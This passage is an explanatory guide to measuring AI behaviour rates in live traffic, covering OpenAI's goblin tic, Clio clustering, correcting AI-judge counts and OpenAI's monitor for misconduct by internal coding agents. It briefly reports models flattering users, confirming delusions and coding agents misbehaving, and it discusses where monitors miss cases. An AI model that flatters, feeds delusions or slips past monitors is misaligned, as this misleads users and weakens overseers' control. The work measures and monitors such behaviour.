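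OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model writes many answers to the same task and training favours those that a reward signal scores highly. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

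Comparing answers to the same task is sensible because it rules out the possibility that some tasks are just more likely to produce goblins. However, the 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't show how large the advantage was in any of them. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, which may be why they scored higher. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of the playful style.

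The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so OpenAI still had to explain the third of mentions that occurred without them. It tracked the mention rate during training and found that it rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from answers given with the instructions to answers given without them. This probably happened because developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and it also led OpenAI to other tic words: raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

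OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models in ChatGPT, dropped. The drop reflected a change in segments rather than in the model. If every Nerdy user had switched to another setting and seen goblins mentioned as often as other users of that setting did, mentions per response would have fallen by 66% without any change to the model's weights. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without one, so the March drop did not mean the problem was fixed.

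### Rises without a starting rate

A 175% increase makes the new rate 2.75 times the old one, but how noticeable that is depends on the starting rate, which the text of OpenAI's account omits. If "goblin" had appeared in 4 responses per million, it would now appear in 11, and almost no user would notice. If it had appeared in 1 response in 100, it would now appear in nearly 3, and regular users would see it several times a week. OpenAI's flattery figures for GPT-5 also omit the starting rate.

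Larger multiples have the same problem. *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while* (Kerns, 2026) reports that mentions "apparently" rose nearly 40-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If the starting rate was 4 per million responses, a 40-fold rise would bring it to 160 per million, or one response in 6,250. Kerns doesn't give the starting rate or say which users the figure covers, and a 40-fold rise among Nerdy users alone would be a much smaller change than one across ChatGPT.

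Small counts also vary by chance. Suppose a business finds 4 mentions of goblins in one month's sample and 11 in an equally large sample the next month. That is also a rise of 175%, but an unchanged model would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eight. ChatGPT's traffic is so large that chance is unlikely to explain OpenAI's figures. A smaller operator's chart should show the raw counts beside the percentage.

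Testing more words makes it more likely that some will appear to change by chance. If an analyst checks 500 words and accepts any change that chance would produce at most one time in twenty, about 25 words will pass even when nothing has changed. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend finding candidate patterns in one sample and testing them in another.

### How word queries fail

When OpenAI examined its list of creatures, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Legitimate uses inflate the count and can hide changes. Suppose that 950 responses a week mention frogs for good reasons and 50 as a tic. If the tic triples, the total rises by only 10%, from 1,000 to 1,100.

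Wu and colleagues deal with this by reporting two rates:

- Incidence = responses that contain the pattern ÷ all eligible responses.
- Unwarranted incidence = responses in which a reader judges at least one use of the pattern unnecessary or inappropriate ÷ all eligible responses.

Software can compute incidence every day. Unwarranted incidence needs a reader, so an operator might estimate it from a monthly sample.

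Searching for a single word can also undercount a behaviour that appears in other words. A chart of "goblin" would have missed mentions of raccoons and pigeons, which OpenAI regards as part of the same habit.

A bigger gap is that a list of English tics misses those in other languages. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese* relays WIRED's reporting that ChatGPT kept giving Chinese users a phrase that translates literally as "I will catch you steadily", which became a meme in China. Translating an English list into Chinese would not add this phrase. Chinese text also has no spaces between words, so the analyst needs rules for splitting it into words. An operator with many Chinese users needs a list compiled by people who read Chinese.

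A model can also change its wording while the underlying tendency remains. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids the model to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query." If the instruction worked, it would lower the goblin count, but it wouldn't change the weights, and the model might still be whimsical in words that the list doesn't cover. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so programmers can compare the model's behaviour with and without it.

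The analyst causes the last failure by changing the query. If someone adds "raccoon" and "pigeon" to it in March, the line jumps in March. Ben Vanik's phrase detector for Claude Code had a similar weakness, because he added phrases after each incident. Rerunning the new query over the old logs removes the jump. If the company has already deleted the old logs, it can run both versions of the query for a few weeks and plot the results as separate lines.

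### Estimating a query's precision and recall

Precision and recall describe how well a query works. Precision is the share of its matches that are real cases of the behaviour, and recall is the share of all real cases that it finds. Measuring them requires people to read samples, preferably without knowing which model version wrote each response.

A query's precision (the share of its matches that are real cases) is easier to estimate than its recall (the share of real cases that it matches). Suppose a query for flattery matches 2,000 of a million responses. Staff read 200 of the matches, chosen at random, and judge 150 to be flattery. Precision is about 75%, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points, so the matches contain around 1,500 real cases.

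To estimate recall, staff have to look for the cases the query missed among the other 998,000 responses. Suppose they spend a week reading 1,000 of these, chosen at random, and find 2 cases of flattery. That suggests about 2,000 missed cases and a recall of 1,500 ÷ 3,500, or 43%. But with only two cases to extrapolate from, the true number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 240 to 7,200, which puts recall between 17% and 86%.

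Staff can find more missed cases for the same amount of reading if they read results from a looser query. The team could, for example, run a search by meaning with a low cut-off that picks up another 20,000 responses. If staff read 500 of these and find 45 cases, the 20,000 responses contain about 1,800 missed cases, with a plausible range of 1,300 to 2,300. The original query's recall is then about 45%, and probably between 40% and 54%. This is an upper estimate, because the looser query will also miss some flattery.

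The team has to measure precision and recall again when the model changes. In this example there are about 3,300 real cases, and the query matches 1,500 of them plus 500 harmless responses, for a total of 2,000. Suppose a new version flatters just as often but in new phrases, and recall falls to 25%. The query now matches 825 real cases and the same 500 harmless responses, for a total of 1,325. The chart shows flattery down by a third, although the true rate hasn't changed. An analyst can correct the rate using up-to-date figures for precision and recall, as with rates measured by AI judges.

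### Clustering with Clio

All of this assumes that the analyst knows what to look for and may read the responses. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for cases where neither is true. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Anthropic calls each such attribute a facet. Software computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
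2. An embedding model turns the answers into lists of numbers, and an algorithm called k-means sorts them into a chosen number of groups, placing each answer in the group whose average is nearest.
3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. Clio arranges the groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy. Analysts can browse it as a map and colour the groups by, for example, their growth or the share of conversations with a refusal.

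Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, so a company could process a million conversations a day for under $500. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, so its accuracy on them is probably lower.

Clustering is useful after a launch, when new behaviour may not yet have a name to search for. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer's desktop, then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. Staff used the results to refine the company's safety measures. Clio has also grouped abusive requests that came from many accounts and were formatted in ways a plain text search would have missed.

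Clustering conversations can also reveal another detector's errors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for harmfulness, then compared each cluster's average score with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The clusters where they differed showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed sexual content when the user asked for a translation. The comparison treats the model's score as the truth, so it can't reveal mistakes that both detectors make.

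Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of its answers about each conversation and out of the cluster descriptions. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. A final model removes any description that still contains private information. Anthropic relaxes these rules when it looks for abuse. It then keeps small clusters, can trace results to accounts, and may let a few authorised staff read flagged conversations.

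### What analysts lose when they cannot read the text

The minimum cluster size filters out rare behaviour. If 30 conversations in a sample of 250,000 share a new fault and the minimum is 50, the fault won't appear as its own cluster. At the same rate, a million conversations a day would include 120 with the fault. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent.

Behaviour is also harder to cluster than topics. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let three outside research groups study Claude's traffic with it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) contains the guidance it wrote for them, which describes four problems. A model asked to name a fault in every conversation will find one, however small. Cluster titles overstate problems, so ordinary agreement with a user may be labelled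 "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The published accuracy figures cover topics, so they are not evidence that clusters judging the model's behaviour are accurate.

If a flattery cluster grows from 2% to 3% of conversations between two runs, that is weak evidence of a change in behaviour. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure prevalence, and clusters to learn what each category contains.

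Analysts who can't read the conversations also struggle to notice a badly worded question. Anthropic revises its own questions many times over several weeks. Outside researchers couldn't do this because each attempt would have needed another privacy review, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative chat than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withdrew one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault.

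In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford group (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026, but they checked their model against only 10 hand-labelled WildChat conversations for each question. The model agreed with their labels 56% of the time at first, and they rewrote its instructions until it agreed on every one. Because they tuned and tested on the same conversations, the final 100% is not evidence of accuracy on new ones. Even with 10 new conversations, a model that was wrong 26% of the time would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

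They also checked that the labels were well spread across the categories. This would expose a model that always gave the same answer, but random labels would easily pass it. Their finding that 49.7% of conversations contain some friction may be roughly right, but they can't check it by reading a few hundred conversations, because the data they received contain only totals for each cluster.

Similar difficulties affect trends over time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to look for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion of persecution. In conversations that users had submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 that month, which may explain the rise,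 but the people who send feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more and confided in it more. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any version of the model.

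## Estimating how common a behaviour is with an AI judge

Searching and clustering help staff find a behaviour, but to estimate how common it is, an operator needs a random sample of labelled responses. Few companies can pay people to read tens of thousands of responses a week, so an AI judge does most of the labelling. The judge is a model that reads a response and labels whether it shows a defined behaviour. People label a smaller subset to find out how often the judge is wrong, and the operator uses those error rates to correct the judge's count.

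### Writing the rubric

The judge's rubric turns the definition of the behaviour into instructions. If the rubric has no category for a problem, the judge will file it under another one. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The judge scored the agent on understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising its replies, and could add a note about a suspected bug. In 220 simulated conversations, 114 of these notes described trouble with confirming an order or with the contents of the basket. The judge scored 113 of them under brand voice. A chart of those scores would have led people to try to fix the agent's tone instead of its order handling.

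The judge also needs enough of the conversation to apply the rubric. The coffee brand's judge did better on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than on faults that depended on earlier turns, such as an item in the basket that the customer never ordered. For agents, the judge needs the tool calls as well as the text.

### Drawing the sample

Every response in the eligible traffic needs a known chance of entering the sample. A sample of conversations that users report doesn't meet this condition. Suppose 1% of responses flatter the user, and users report 5% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 responses, users report 50 flattering ones and 495 others, so flattery makes up 9% of the reports. If a news story about flattery then doubles the rate at which users report it, flattery's share of the reports rises to 17%, although the model hasn't changed.

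Conversations that a detector has flagged are no better, because they leave out every case it missed.

Responses don't all need the same chance of being sampled, but if the chances differ between segments, the operator has to weight each segment by its real share of traffic. For example, an operator worried about health advice might sample 5,000 health responses and 5,000 others, even though health makes up only a tenth of the traffic. If the behaviour occurs in 3% of the health responses and 0.5% of the others, the unweighted average is 1.75%, but the prevalence is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.75%.

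### Getting labels from people

People should label their subset without seeing the judge's answers. Their labels serve as the truth but still contain mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations, one found 15 defects and the other 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one person had overlooked. If people and the judge tend to miss the same cases, the judge's measured recall will be too high.

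Recall is hard to estimate when a behaviour is rare. If 0.1% of responses show the behaviour, a random subset of 2,000 will contain about two cases, which is far too few. Operators can add cases from other sources, such as a loose search by meaning, but the recall they measure then applies to the kind of cases those sources find.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Correcting the count takes the judge's recall and its specificity, which is the share of harmless responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose a judge has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, which sounds excellent. This is what it does with 100,000 responses when the true rate doubles:

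| | True rate 0.10% | True rate 0.20% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 200 |
| Real cases flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 500 | 499 |
| All flags | 580 | 659 |
| Flagged rate | 0.58% | 0.66% |

The behaviour has become twice as common, but the rate on the chart rises by only about a seventh. Harmless responses are so numerous that, even at a false alarm rate of half a percent, false alarms far outnumber real cases.

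The correction follows from the way the flags add up, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Flags come either from real cases or from harmless responses, so:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

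Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the first column it gives (0.0058 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0008 ÷ 0.795, or 0.10%. In the second it gives 0.0016 ÷ 0.795, or 0.20%.

This judge overstates a behaviour's rate when the true rate is below about 2.4% and understates it when the true rate is above that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for this threshold, which is (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − specificity − recall).

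*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) contains an example of the correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made a similar point. On 164 labelled pairs, its recall was 61 out of 70 and its specificity was 91 out of 94, so the estimated true rate is (flagged rate − 0.032) ÷ 0.840. This correction works for common behaviours but is unreliable for rare ones, because three false alarms out of 94 are compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%, and any flagged rate below 3.2% gives a negative estimate.

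### Uncertainty when the behaviour is rare

The corrected rate inherits the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the sample. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, the square of the standard error:

variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + *t*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*r* + *s* − 1)²

Here *f* is the flagged rate among *n* judged responses, *t* is the corrected rate, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity. People have labelled *m*₀ responses as harmless and *m*₁ as real cases.

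Suppose the operator in the example has 100,000 judged responses, 1,000 labelled harmless ones and 100 labelled real cases. The estimate of 0.10% has a margin of error of 0.55 percentage points, so the true rate could be anything from zero to 0.65%. About 99% of the variance comes from the second term, uncertainty about specificity, so judging more responses would barely help. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then splitting the remaining labels between real and harmless cases to make the interval as short as possible. In this example, nearly all the remaining labels should go to harmless responses.

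Using a judge can require more human labelling than doing without one. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of testing whether a failure rate is below a limit, one using human labels alone and the other using many judge labels corrected with the same human labels. It derives the condition under which the judge helps, and confirms it in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies. The judge in the example falls far short of that condition. To measure a rate of 0.10% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 15,000 random responses without the judge. With it, they would have to label about 120,000 to measure its specificity precisely enough. The judge would start to reduce the number of human labels needed at a specificity of about 99.95%.

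Feng and colleagues also found that every practical method did worse than an ideal test that used the judge's exact error rates. They warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, as they are for most operators watching for serious misconduct.

Operators can avoid much of this trouble by reading some of the flagged responses to estimate the judge's precision, as they would for a query. In the example, about 14% of the 580 flags are real. If staff read a random 200 of them, they can estimate that between 52 and 108 of the 580 are real. Dividing by the recall of 80% gives a true rate between 0.07% and 0.14%. These 200 labels are more useful than 1,000 labels on harmless responses, because the operator no longer needs to know the specificity. The operator still needs to estimate recall, which is now the weakest part of the calculation.

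Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the rate in the human-labelled subset. It then adjusts that rate by the difference between the judge's flagged rate in the whole sample and in the subset, giving the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. In Feng and colleagues' tests, it usually outperformed their own method. However, Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the labelled subset comes from different traffic, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid when the traffic mix changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference therefore suits an operator who labels a fresh random subset each month, but Rogan–Gladen is the better choice for one who has to reuse last year's labels.

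### Standard errors that are too small

The usual standard error reflects only the number of responses in the sample. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also includes variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In his safety and political applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

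In the safety application, three judges rated 141 responses from four models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the result, and disagreements about particular responses for another 17%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings halved the standard error but cost nine times as much.

A larger sample can make a confidence interval from a single judge more misleading, because the interval narrows around that judge's ratings. Messing tested this in a simulation with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. With 2,000 matches, a 95% interval from one judge contained the average across all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. A company with millions of conversations can easily get a very precise estimate of how its judge rates them, even if other judges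 would rate them differently.

Responses from the same conversation also resemble each other. If a sample has ten responses from each conversation and the correlation between them is 0.3, then 10,000 responses carry about as much information as 2,700 independent ones. The study of scientific reviewers dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole papers 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time, instead of treating every pair of comments as independent.

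Messing's results matter more for the rate a chart shows than for changes in that rate. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel out when a model is compared before and after a change, as long as the biases stay the same and the judge can detect at least part of the change. In his tests of two small models, most of the noise came from the models' own variability rather than the judge. Messing studied how much the answer depends on the choice of judge, while Kaplan used the same judge throughout, so their findings don't conflict.

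In the example, comparing two periods removes the problem with specificity. With 100,000 responses in each period, the estimated increase is 0.10 points, with a margin of error of 0.09. The increase is only just distinguishable from zero, but this estimate is much better than the estimate of either period's level on its own.

The weak point is the assumption that the judge's biases stay the same, since a new model may write in a way that makes the judge less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two models' answers to biology questions. It measured a judge's quality by recall + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could make the less accurate model appear better with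 high confidence.

These judges were poor, and the formula magnifies errors more when the denominator is small. But small changes in a good judge's accuracy can also distort the estimate. If specificity falls from 99.5% to 99.4% on a new model's responses, the corrected rate rises by about 0.13 percentage points even if behaviour hasn't changed, which is more than the original rate. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model and reporting the difference with its uncertainty. For a dashboard, that means labelling new responses after every major release.

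### When the judge changes

A new version of the judge causes a sudden change in the charted rate. Suppose the new version has the same recall of 80% but a specificity of 99.8%. If the true rate stays at 0.10%, the flagged rate falls from 0.58% to 0.28% because the judge is more accurate, but the drop looks like an improvement in the model's behaviour.

It is hard to predict whether a new version of a judge will be stricter or more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several models score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations on a small test set and 0.73 on a larger one. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. A new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. The models were scoring proposals rather than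 labelling behaviour, so the sizes of these shifts may not carry over, but an operator can't assume that a newer judge will be stricter.

The operator can fix this by scoring one old random sample with both judges before retiring the old one. Since the responses are identical, any difference comes from the judge. On a sample of 100,000, the old judge would flag about 580 responses and the new one about 280. As with a changed query, the best way to join the series is to rerun the new version on stored samples from earlier months. Multiplying the old figures by 280 ÷ 580 would be wrong because the ratio depends on the true rate. In a month when the true rate was 0.20%, this would give a flagged rate of 0.32%, but the new judge would have flagged 0.36%.

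Recalibrating the scores corrects the average, but many individual labels still differ. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the larger set, the two models put a third of the proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. Recalibration reduced this to 19%. An operator who uses the judge's flags to pick conversations for staff to read will therefore get a different selection after switching models, even if the chart shows no jump.

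A judge model that another company hosts and updates can change without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. Because the items never change, a shift in their scores can't come from the product. In tests where Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. After a change to stricter instructions, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

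For a rare behaviour, the fixed set would have to be large. In 1,000 harmless items, one judge in the example would raise about five false alarms and the other about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scoring a big unlabelled sample with both judges is more sensitive and needs no human labels, but it only works if the operator knows the judge has changed and still has access to the old version.

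### What a count of zero shows

If a behaviour has a true rate of *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* random responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if no cases are found, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. If people read 10,000 random responses and find no cases, the rate is probably below 0.03%.

If the judge misses some cases, the upper bound rises to 3/(*n* × recall). Finding no cases in 10,000 responses then gives an upper bound of 0.0375% at 80% recall and 0.15% at 20% recall. The bound can't be calculated without knowing the recall, and a judge with zero recall gives no bound.

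In one batch of 100 conversations with the coffee-ordering agent, the automatic pass/fail check reported no failures. Someone who trusted that result could have concluded that fewer than 3% of conversations had a defect, but a person reading the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the judge's quality scores.

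The correction formula can't correct a flagged rate of zero either. The numerator becomes specificity − 1, which is never positive, so the formula estimates the true rate as zero or less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated conversations contained an unusually large share of difficult cases, so 23 defects in 100 conversations is not an estimate for ordinary customers, but a check that can't register a defect will return zero whatever the true rate is.

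### OpenAI's figures for its internal coding agents

*How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use. The model reads the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and grades any misconduct by severity. Over tens of millions of runs, it raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level.

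If we cautiously read "tens of millions" as 20 million, the moderate alerts amount to one run in 20,000. Even if every alert were false, the specificity at this level would be at least 99.995%. The judge in the earlier example, with a specificity of 99.5%, would have raised 100,000 false alerts. OpenAI's monitor therefore rarely flags harmless runs, and staff can realistically read everything it flags.

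The count is less informative about how many runs involved moderate misconduct. The 1,000 alerts could mean 2,000 such runs if every alert was correct but the monitor missed half of the real cases, or 500 if it caught every real case but half of the alerts were false. The count could also change with the judge. Given Zhang and Yang's results, a rise in alerts after a switch to GPT-5.5 might only mean that the new judge was stricter.

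For the highest level, a perfect monitor would put the upper bound at 3 ÷ 20 million, or about one run in 6.7 million. With a recall of 50% it would be one in 3.3 million, and with 10%, one in 670,000. These are all low rates, so the absence of alerts at this level is evidence that the worst conduct was rare, provided that the monitor can recognise it and grade it correctly. A severe case that the monitor graded as moderate would be among the 1,000 alerts instead. The bound also leaves out the small part of the traffic, under 0.1%, that OpenAI wasn't yet monitoring. Those runs came mainly from unusual setups, so the bound may not hold for them.

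OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as behaviour nobody had reported. This is encouraging but doesn't establish the monitor's recall, because employees are most likely to notice conspicuous cases, which are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Suppose there were 1,000 real cases, 100 of them obvious, and employees reported 40 of the obvious ones. A monitor that flagged all 100 obvious cases and 90 of the other 900 would catch everything employees reported, but its recall would be only 19%.

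The number of reports matters as well. Even if employees' reports were a random sample of the real cases, 20 matches out of 20 would be compatible with a recall as low as 86%. Reading unflagged runs at random would avoid the bias towards obvious cases but is a slow way to learn about rare events. If staff read 3,000 unflagged runs and found nothing, the upper bound on the share that are missed cases would be 0.1%, or 20,000 in 20 million runs.

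## Fixed tests and replayed conversations

An accurate behaviour rate doesn't show whether the model or its users have changed. In the earlier example, where extra health questions raised the refusal rate from 1.5% to 2.5%, a fixed test set would have shown no rise, because its mix of questions never changes.

Fixed tests are less realistic than live traffic. The people who write the set choose how many questions of each kind it contains, so a 4% failure rate on the set doesn't mean that 4% of responses to users fail. The set also goes out of date, and it can miss faults entirely, as Anthropic's tests did in 2025. Replay is a compromise in which a new model gets the opening of a past real conversation and writes the next response. The prompts are real and stay constant, but they can still go out of date.

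### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly all 1,000 composite, so it scored about 50%. The prompt asked the model to work step by step. The March version did, but the June version usually gave a one-word answer. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6%, so much of the fall probably reflects a change in how GPT-4 followed the instruction.

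Changing the scoring rule could also reverse the result. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%. The marks caused problems for a company that fed the output straight into other software, but a programmer copying code from a chat window was better off with the June version.

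Chen and colleagues also asked 1,506 questions from opinion polls, and GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of them changed between March and June. They ran each version twice to find out how much of this was chance. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness explains only a small part of the 27%.

They had set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to a low 0.1. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts 20 or 30 times at zero, and the number of distinct answers from GPT-4o mini averaged 24% of the number of runs. This figure is a poor measure of behaviour because it counts harmless rewording as a difference, but it shows that an operator can't assume the model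 has changed whenever an answer does.

### One model name, two months apart

OpenAI's API offered a version of GPT-5 as gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that the company can point at a newer version without telling anyone. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 and compared the results with a test from mid-August, shortly after GPT-5's launch.

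Both tests used the same 14 opening messages about conspiracies, apparent mania and pseudoscience. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. GPT-5 graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back. In August the harmful behaviours outweighed the helpful ones by roughly ten to one, and in October it was the other way round.

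Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and nobody reran the August version to see how much its score varied by chance. However, GPT-4o scored about the same in both months, and a change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have moved its score too. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the model it served under the same name. OpenAI also claimed that October that an update had improved GPT-5's replies to distressed users, which fits the direction of the change.

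The size of the swing is harder to interpret because only the opening messages were fixed, and Kimi K2 wrote the later ones in response to the model's replies. If the model encourages a delusion on turn 2, the simulated user may go further on turn 3, which gives the model more to encourage. A modest change in the model's replies could therefore produce a large change in the score, although real conversations can escalate in the same way.

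Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants hold the conversations by hand in ChatGPT. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI describes the API versions as a way to test the models in ChatGPT. An outsider who tests the API weekly could therefore record changes that ChatGPT's users never experience and miss changes that they do.

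### How Kaplan measures small changes

None of these comparisons includes the smallest change it could have detected. Kaplan designed a method that does, and tried it on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Only the Qwen model can reason before it answers.

The test questions come in families, each consisting of six paraphrases of one underlying question, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Thirty families (180 prompts) test self-interest, meaning whether the model declines money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Another 30 test whether it accepts human oversight. A further 35 standalone prompts are harmful requests. A third model labels the answers, and the share with the desired label is the aligned rate.

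Each comparison is paired, meaning that both versions answer the same prompts and the analysis uses the difference on each prompt. Suppose an old version fails 100 of 1,000 prompts and a new one fails 130. The rise of 3 percentage points would have a margin of error of 2.8 points if the versions had answered different prompts. With the same prompts, of which 80 were failed by both versions, 20 by only the old one and 50 by only the new one, the margin is 1.6 points.

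A null test shows how much apparent change is noise. Kaplan had each version answer every prompt twice and compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. Across 40 versions and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

To check that the method detects real changes, Kaplan created some of known strength. He trained copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions and answers, and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He used eleven shares from 0% to 100% for Qwen, and 0%, 75%, 90% and 100% for Llama. The baseline for each comparison is the copy trained only on correct answers, because even harmless training changes a model. With reasoning switched off, Qwen's baseline copy refused harmful requests at a rate 31 percentage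 points lower than the original model.

The smallest detectable shift is the smallest change that the test would find 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for the usual 5% significance test and 0.84 for the 80% chance of success. Kaplan calculated the standard error by resampling whole families, because the six paraphrases tend to get similar answers. For self-interest, the results were:

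| Model | Typical aligned rate | Smallest detectable shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 95% | 2.5 to 3.2 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 85% | 6.5 to 8.0 |
| Llama | 63% | 8.3 to 10.8 |

Answers vary less when nearly all are aligned, which is why the test is most sensitive for Qwen with reasoning on. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of families, so halving the detectable shift takes four times as many families. To detect a 5-point shift in Llama, Kaplan would need up to about 140 families (30 × (10.8 ÷ 5)²). A better judge would barely help, since labelling accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise.

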